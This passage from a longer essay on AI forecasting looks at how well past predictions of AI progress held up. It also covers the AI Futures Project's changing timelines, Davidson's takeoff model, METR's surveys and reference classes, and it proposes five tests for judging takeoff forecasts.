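Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes arguments that AI could complete eight-hour tasks half the time by the middle of that year. AI did not reach that level, and the author became substantially more doubtful about AGI before 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that events had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace it predicted, and later revised the figure to 75 per cent.

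Todd may also be too kind to company leaders. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five by September and counted four as misses. Three of the four came from heads of AI companies. Sam Altman predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei that AI would write 90 per cent of code by then, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Amodei's prediction fits Todd's rule fairly well, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by 2026. Musk's is harder to excuse, because the best models of late 2026 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. The site picks the most publicised predictions, so it would be unfair to apply its success rate of one in five to everything company leaders have said.

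### The sceptics' record

Predictions that AI will *not* do something also need to specify an event and a date, but many sceptical claims specify neither. For example, Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, a claim too vague for any result to settle exactly when it would be wrong.

Some sceptics took positions that could be checked. In January 2023, just after ChatGPT did not do well on his midterm exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get A grades on five out of six of his exams before 2029. That March, GPT-4 got an A on the first exam he tried it on, though the bet still has more than two years to run. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted great advances by AI in mathematics, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

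Other sceptical forecasts are still open. Allen and Greaves's doubts about a singularity by 2045 can't be settled for years. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* will be easy to score because its title gives a date, but one of its arguments already looks weak. It relies on most experts and superforecasters putting AGI 50 or 100 years away, and their shorter-term forecasts have since proved too slow. In spring 2026 the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AGI by 2050, if it arrives this century at all.

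Sceptics have also been right. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked Simon's forecasts in 1965, and as he expected, they had not come true by the dates Simon gave. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thought hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but the sceptics' forecast was more accurate. In early 2025 most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by the end of 2026, and there hasn't been one.

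Sceptics shouldn't get much credit for the easiest of these predictions. Anyone who had predicted every year since 1958 that human-level AI would not arrive in the next twelve months would have been right almost every time without any skill. In the 2022 tournament, always predicting no change also beat individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Sceptics deserve more credit for correct predictions that informed opponents thought likely to fail, such as Dreyfus's.

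### Benchmark scores and real-world effects

Recent errors about benchmarks mostly ran low. Errors about AI's effects on the world were more mixed, and many ran high.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) examined forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, on 69 AI questions that had clear answers by June 2023. It found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly high, but the difference could be due to chance. Forecasters also found AI hard to predict in general, with an average score of 0.7 (higher is better), compared with 2.17 for all of the site's questions with numerical answers.

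The same division appears in one forecaster's predictions. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed story of the next five years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked it claim by claim. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet split between ideological camps. The propaganda fell short of what he had feared, and the rest mostly didn't happen. Nardo argues that this is because forecasters can extend a straight line on a graph of AI's abilities but have no such line for politics.

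Revenue forecasts are the main exception. The AI Digest's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point, but that explains only part of the gap, because many of them assumed revenue would double or triple in a year when it grew nearly fivefold. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd may have overcorrected by forecasting $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

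AI revenue can rise quickly without much change in the wider economy. The AI Digest's forecasters underestimated revenue but greatly overestimated public concern. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 per cent did. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological and chemical weapons risk from its models to "high", which it did.

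So "social effects" is too broad a category for forecasts of them to share a single bias. Forecasters seem to have done worst on effects that depended on many people changing what they did, as with political views, hospital staffing or the use of agents at work, whereas a company can raise a benchmark score by itself.

### Why good benchmark forecasts don't validate forecasts of takeoff

Someone who predicted in 2022 that AI would soon win a gold medal in mathematics deserves more attention than someone who thought it almost impossible. But that success doesn't show that they are right about an intelligence explosion. The successful forecasts mostly assumed that a trend would continue, while a fast takeoff requires the trend to keep getting steeper.

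Suppose AI can reliably complete three-hour tasks today. One forecaster expects that length to double every four months. Another expects the first doubling to take four months and each later one to take 10 per cent less time than the one before. After one year, the first predicts 24 hours and the second about 32. Measurements of task length are uncertain by more than this difference, so both forecasts would probably look good. But after three years, the first predicts about 1,500 hours and the second more than ten million.

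The benchmarks also leave out most of what determines takeoff speed, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find and whether thinking can replace experiments. Epoch AI points out that even RE-Bench, which METR designed to track the automation of AI research, consists of well-defined tasks with quick feedback. Real research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. An AI could beat the human standard on RE-Bench, as the best models did in 2025, while people still did much of the work of improving AI.

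People who agree about benchmarks can therefore still disagree about nearly everything else. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, differ mainly about how much high scores mean. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected it later. But the two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's small advantage was not statistically significant.

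The 2022 tournament gives the most direct evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, so accuracy on short-term questions did not help predict who was more worried about AI. The questions covered climate and weapons as well as AI, so a test on AI alone might find a stronger link.

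More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. The result will show which group was closer about the arrival of AGI, but not how quickly AI would improve after that.

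## How should a forecast of takeoff speed be judged?

People who forecast benchmark scores well may still be wrong about takeoff, so readers need other ways to judge their takeoff forecasts. Takeoff speed refers to an interval of time, but most published forecasts give only a date for the arrival of one very capable AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things that people might be counting down to, including the first AI with a particular ability, the end of human involvement in AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A forecaster could be right about one of these dates and wrong about another by years.

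### How Davidson's model produces a takeoff speed

Davidson's 2023 model does forecast an interval, the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Davidson counts a task if companies could profitably hand it to AI with less than a year's work, even if none has done so. The model has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train AI that can do every task. Davidson's median was 10^36 arithmetic operations, using the algorithms of 2020.
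2. Estimate how much less the 20 per cent AI would need. His best guess was 10,000 times less.
3. Project the growth of effective compute. In the model, spending rises as AI becomes more valuable, and AI does more and more of the research on chips and algorithms.
4. Calculate how long effective compute takes to cross the 10,000-fold gap.

Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during the takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take 5.7 years at a steady fivefold a year and two years at a hundredfold. His central estimate of about three years implies average growth of about 22-fold a year. Assuming no sudden jumps in progress, he gave about a 15 per cent chance to a takeoff of less than one year and about 60 per cent to one of less than five years.

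The answer depends heavily on the two quantities in steps 1 and 2, which nobody can yet measure. If training the final AI took only 10^31 operations, takeoff would be much faster, because an AI that is easy to build can't be far beyond the 20 per cent version. Davidson called his probabilities "not robust" and thought he would probably find them unreasonable in hindsight.

In the model, the date of full automation is also a poor guide to takeoff speed. If the final AI is equally hard to build, a takeoff that is two years shorter delays full automation by about three years, because AI starts to help with research later. A fast takeoff in ability might also barely show in economic statistics at first. Davidson guessed that companies would need about ten years to go from using AI for 20 per cent of these tasks to using it for more than 95 per cent, even if AI took only three years to become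 able to do them.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can give 2027 a higher chance than any other year and still think these advances will probably come later.

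By the end of 2025 their group, the AI Futures Project, had pushed back its median forecast for full coding automation by three to five years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the change mainly to improvements in the group's model of how AI automates AI research, and less to new evidence about AI.

The group's dates then moved earlier. The table shows the dates by which two of its members gave even odds of an "automated coder" existing, meaning an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

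| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mostly to METR's time horizon growing faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also assumed that an automated coder would need to succeed at three-year tasks 80 per cent of the time, but he lowered this to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, lowering the requirement alone moves the date about six months earlier.

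The time horizon has a serious weakness as a basis for dates, because nobody knows how long a task an automated coder would have to manage. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced a method based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method treats the amount above 1 as AI's contribution and assumes this contribution grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. AI's contribution then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

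The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.5 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

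The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because researchers he respects thought the growth was slower. All the dates in the table fall within two years of one another, so fairly large errors in the inputs don't change the forecast much. An error in the shape of the curve would matter much more, because the automated coder would never arrive if uplift levelled off at 10.

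On 10 November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. This was a very large change for Lifland, whose August median for an automated coder, a less demanding milestone, had been January 2030.

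Several methods gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Most of the simpler ones extend recent trends at Anthropic, such as the uplift reported by its staff or the share of research tasks it has automated. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than if they used separate evidence.

The earliest date came from the group's full model, which simulates many futures with different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the speed-up they inferred from METR's result. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 per cent. The simulations they kept were therefore unusual ones, from a model that had just made a large error. The date moved later when they also required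 a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

### Other forecasts from 2026

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 there will be AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. AI might have that ability well before any company let it do so. Clark also gave a 30 per cent chance by 2027 and based his case mainly on benchmark trends, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Neither number is a forecast of how fast AI would improve afterwards.

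Christiano's view covers both arrival and speed. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1. This is compatible with his 2018 argument for a gradual takeoff, in which AI that is mediocre at research comes before AI that is excellent at it. Mediocre AI researchers now exist, and his new forecast is about how soon excellent ones will follow.

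Others expect a longer wait. Mowshowitz thought the AI Futures Project had moved in the right direction, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in spring, and their median forecast was that AGI, if it arrives, has a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

### METR's pilot survey on acceleration

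The most carefully worded question about speed comes from a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Growth would have to be three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

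The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both groups thought a much faster build-up of physical computing power was unlikely. They expected any sharp acceleration to come mostly from improvements made after a model's main training run.

METR also asked the experts and superforecasters how certain findings would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' estimate would barely change, to 20.5 per cent, and the superforecasters' would rise to 18 per cent. High scores on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would change little, because many participants already expected them by 2027. The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was above 18 per cent and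 the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. A gap remained even when participants assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

The best models have since beaten the human standard on RE-Bench, a result the participants considered weak evidence. Month-long projects would be a better test, but AI is still unreliable on long projects. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had in 2024 and 2025. That finding matters more, but it compares one company with its own earlier pace, while the survey used the field's pace from 2018 to 2024.

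Suppose the two baselines were the same, and progress entered 2027 at twice the old pace. The last two-year period that could satisfy the question is 2027 and 2028. If the pace rose steadily, it would have to reach four times the old pace by the end of 2028 to average three times the old pace over the period. If it stayed at double, it would fall well short. The superforecasters' 8 per cent now looks low if METR's result is right, but the experts' 20 per cent could still be too high. With only 18 participants, some of whom seem to have understood the question differently, neither median is precise enough to support a stronger conclusion.

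### Which past cases resemble a takeoff?

People often judge a forecast by how often similar ones came true. The set of similar cases is called a reference class, and a fast takeoff could belong to at least three.

One reference class for a takeoff forecast is the long list of failed predictions of human-level AI. It gives a fast takeoff a very low chance, but every prediction of a first event fails until the event happens, so the list could contain no successes even if human-level AI were close. The list is better evidence that forecasters are overconfident than that human-level AI is distant.

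Another class is forecasts that computing trends would continue. About 80 per cent of these came true in Albright's study, which better supports the expectation that AI will keep improving. But, like good benchmark forecasts, this class is little help in judging whether progress will accelerate.

The remaining class is abrupt jumps in technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers extrapolated each trend from its past and measured how many years early each advance arrived. In 20 of the trends, at least one advance was worth ten or more years of progress at the old rate, and in 15 of those, at least one was worth a century or more. Some of these trends were too irregular for a jump to mean much, and the researchers confidently attributed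 clear jumps of a century or more to only ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile.

The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these proportions are closer to an upper limit than to an average for technology. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and in recognising images, had a jump of even ten years' progress. A fast takeoff could happen without a jump, since progress can be continuous and still very steep.

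A sudden change in the *rate* of progress is a closer comparison. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted a fairly sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new material appeared in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace called this pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

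The choice of class matters because it sets the probability a person starts from. Suppose one person starts with a 5 per cent chance of a fast takeoff because predictions about AI have usually failed, and another starts with 20 per cent because growth rates in technology sometimes change sharply. Both then see evidence that is six times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it isn't (for example, 60 per cent likely rather than 10 per cent).

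A 5 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by six gives 6 to 19, or 24 per cent. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4, which become 6 to 4, or 60 per cent. Both people have done the arithmetic correctly with the same evidence, but one still thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely and the other now thinks it is likely.

A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise them to 65 and 90 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. METR's assessment and Anthropic's staff surveys describe the same company in overlapping months, so multiplying the odds by six for each may count much of the same evidence twice.

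### Past cases or mechanism?

Some people would rather skip reference classes and ask what drives AI progress and whether those forces will produce a takeoff. The models by Davidson and the AI Futures Project are based on such forces, while Thorstad argues from past cases in which many kinds of growth stopped.

The best argument for relying on past cases is that a model of the mechanism gives its builder too much freedom. Several of its inputs are guesses, and the builder can't include a cause nobody has thought of. The AI Futures Project moved its median forecast by three to five years, mainly because it had improved its model. This suggests the earlier version could have been wrong by at least that much even if every observation in it was right.

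Grace found that the size of British warships had been growing ever faster, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, much like the curves in theories of an intelligence explosion. Shortly before then, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Nobody could have told from the curve alone that shipbuilders were about to reach a limit.

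The best argument for judging a forecast by its mechanism is that a new cause can make past cases irrelevant. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Studying earlier explosives would not have led anyone to expect this, but physicists who understood chain reactions could see that it was possible.

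Intercontinental missiles are an even better example, because Grace thinks a careful observer could have predicted the jump. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, many times faster than any plane of the 1950s. The first one to make the crossing was therefore certain to break the speed record by a huge margin. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so an observer could also have estimated when that would happen.

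That prediction would have worked because the laws of motion were known exactly. The return to R&D, which plays a similar part in the theory of a software loop, is so uncertain that some estimates imply the loop would accelerate and others imply it would fade. Studying the mechanism is still the better way to decide what to measure, since a list of failed predictions can't show whether uplift is growing fast enough to sustain the loop. Until researchers have those measurements, past cases are a good reason to put wide margins around any date a model produces.

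Mowshowitz argued after METR's report that past predictive failures "are not what is important". He is right about other people's failures, because Simon's mistake in 1965 has no effect on what AI will do in 2027. His argument is less convincing when the new forecast comes from the same model that failed. A model that in August gave less than a 4 per cent chance to what has since happened needs to regain some trust before anybody relies on its dates for next year.

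### Five tests

A forecast can earn that trust before its main date arrives. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished that it were more precise and came with predictions about the time before then. Adding what the AI Futures Project's record suggests, a reader could ask whether:

1. the forecaster defines the milestone well enough for people who disagree about AI to agree on whether it has happened;
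2. the forecast includes probabilities, preferably for several dates;
3. it includes predictions for the next year or so that would probably fail if the forecaster were wrong about takeoff;
4. the forecaster has moved dates in both directions as evidence came in;
5. the forecaster states any conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown, and what would break them.

The AI Futures Project's November forecast does well on most of these. Its milestones are clear in principle, though a superhuman AI researcher is hard to recognise from outside because the definition depends on a choice that no company is likely to face. The project's members publish probabilities. In August, for example, Lifland gave an automated coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by October 2070. They have also moved their dates both later and earlier.

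The near-term record of the *AI 2027* forecasters is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo first calculated that progress was running at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which would stretch its one-year takeoff to about a year and a half. By August the group's estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. A critic quoted by the blog Second Thoughts objected that the original 65 per cent came mostly from benchmarks and data centres, and that uplift, AI's contribution to the pace of progress, was at only 17 per cent of the prediction even though it matters most for takeoff. One of the forecasters replied that the revenue of the leading companies had since overtaken the scenario. In November, the group calculated from METR's result that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario. If both uplift figures are right, uplift changed very quickly. But if METR misjudged the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, uplift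 may still be behind the scenario.

The forecast's condition could also make it impossible to test. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down, and if they succeed, the absence of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will prove nothing about their model. They could reduce this problem by saying in advance how long a delay must be to count as substantial.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a sceptical forecast in a discussion with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He doubts that AI can keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of computers and data. He gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that this would happen within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Because it includes numbers and dates, his forecast meets the test of stated probabilities much better than most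 sceptical forecasts do.

The milestone is less precise. Erdil described it as something like ten years of progress in six months. In Patel's summary of the same discussion, Erdil gives around a 20 per cent chance to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which is a different event with a deadline almost a year earlier. Erdil's predictions for 2027 are easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and AI-controlled robots that fold laundry at about human speed. But these are poor tests of his scepticism. Somebody who expects superintelligence in 2027 would predict them too, so they will not support a date of 2040 if they come true. If they fail, the most likely explanation will be that AI is slower than either man expected.

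Erdil seems to have revised his view, since he used to argue that AGI was decades away and 2040 is fourteen years off. A forecast that far ahead also needs a condition covering slowdowns, because a pause of a few years could delay full automation without being evidence of how hard it is.

Seeing whether superhuman AI arrives before 2029 would not settle the argument between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Suppose Erdil gives it a 20 per cent chance and Kokotajlo gives it 60. If it arrives, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome three times the probability Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given that outcome twice the probability Kokotajlo did, 80 per cent against 40. Someone who had trusted them equally should still take the less accurate forecaster seriously. That person would learn more, and sooner, if both men gave odds on how fast Anthropic's models will be improving in the middle of 2027.
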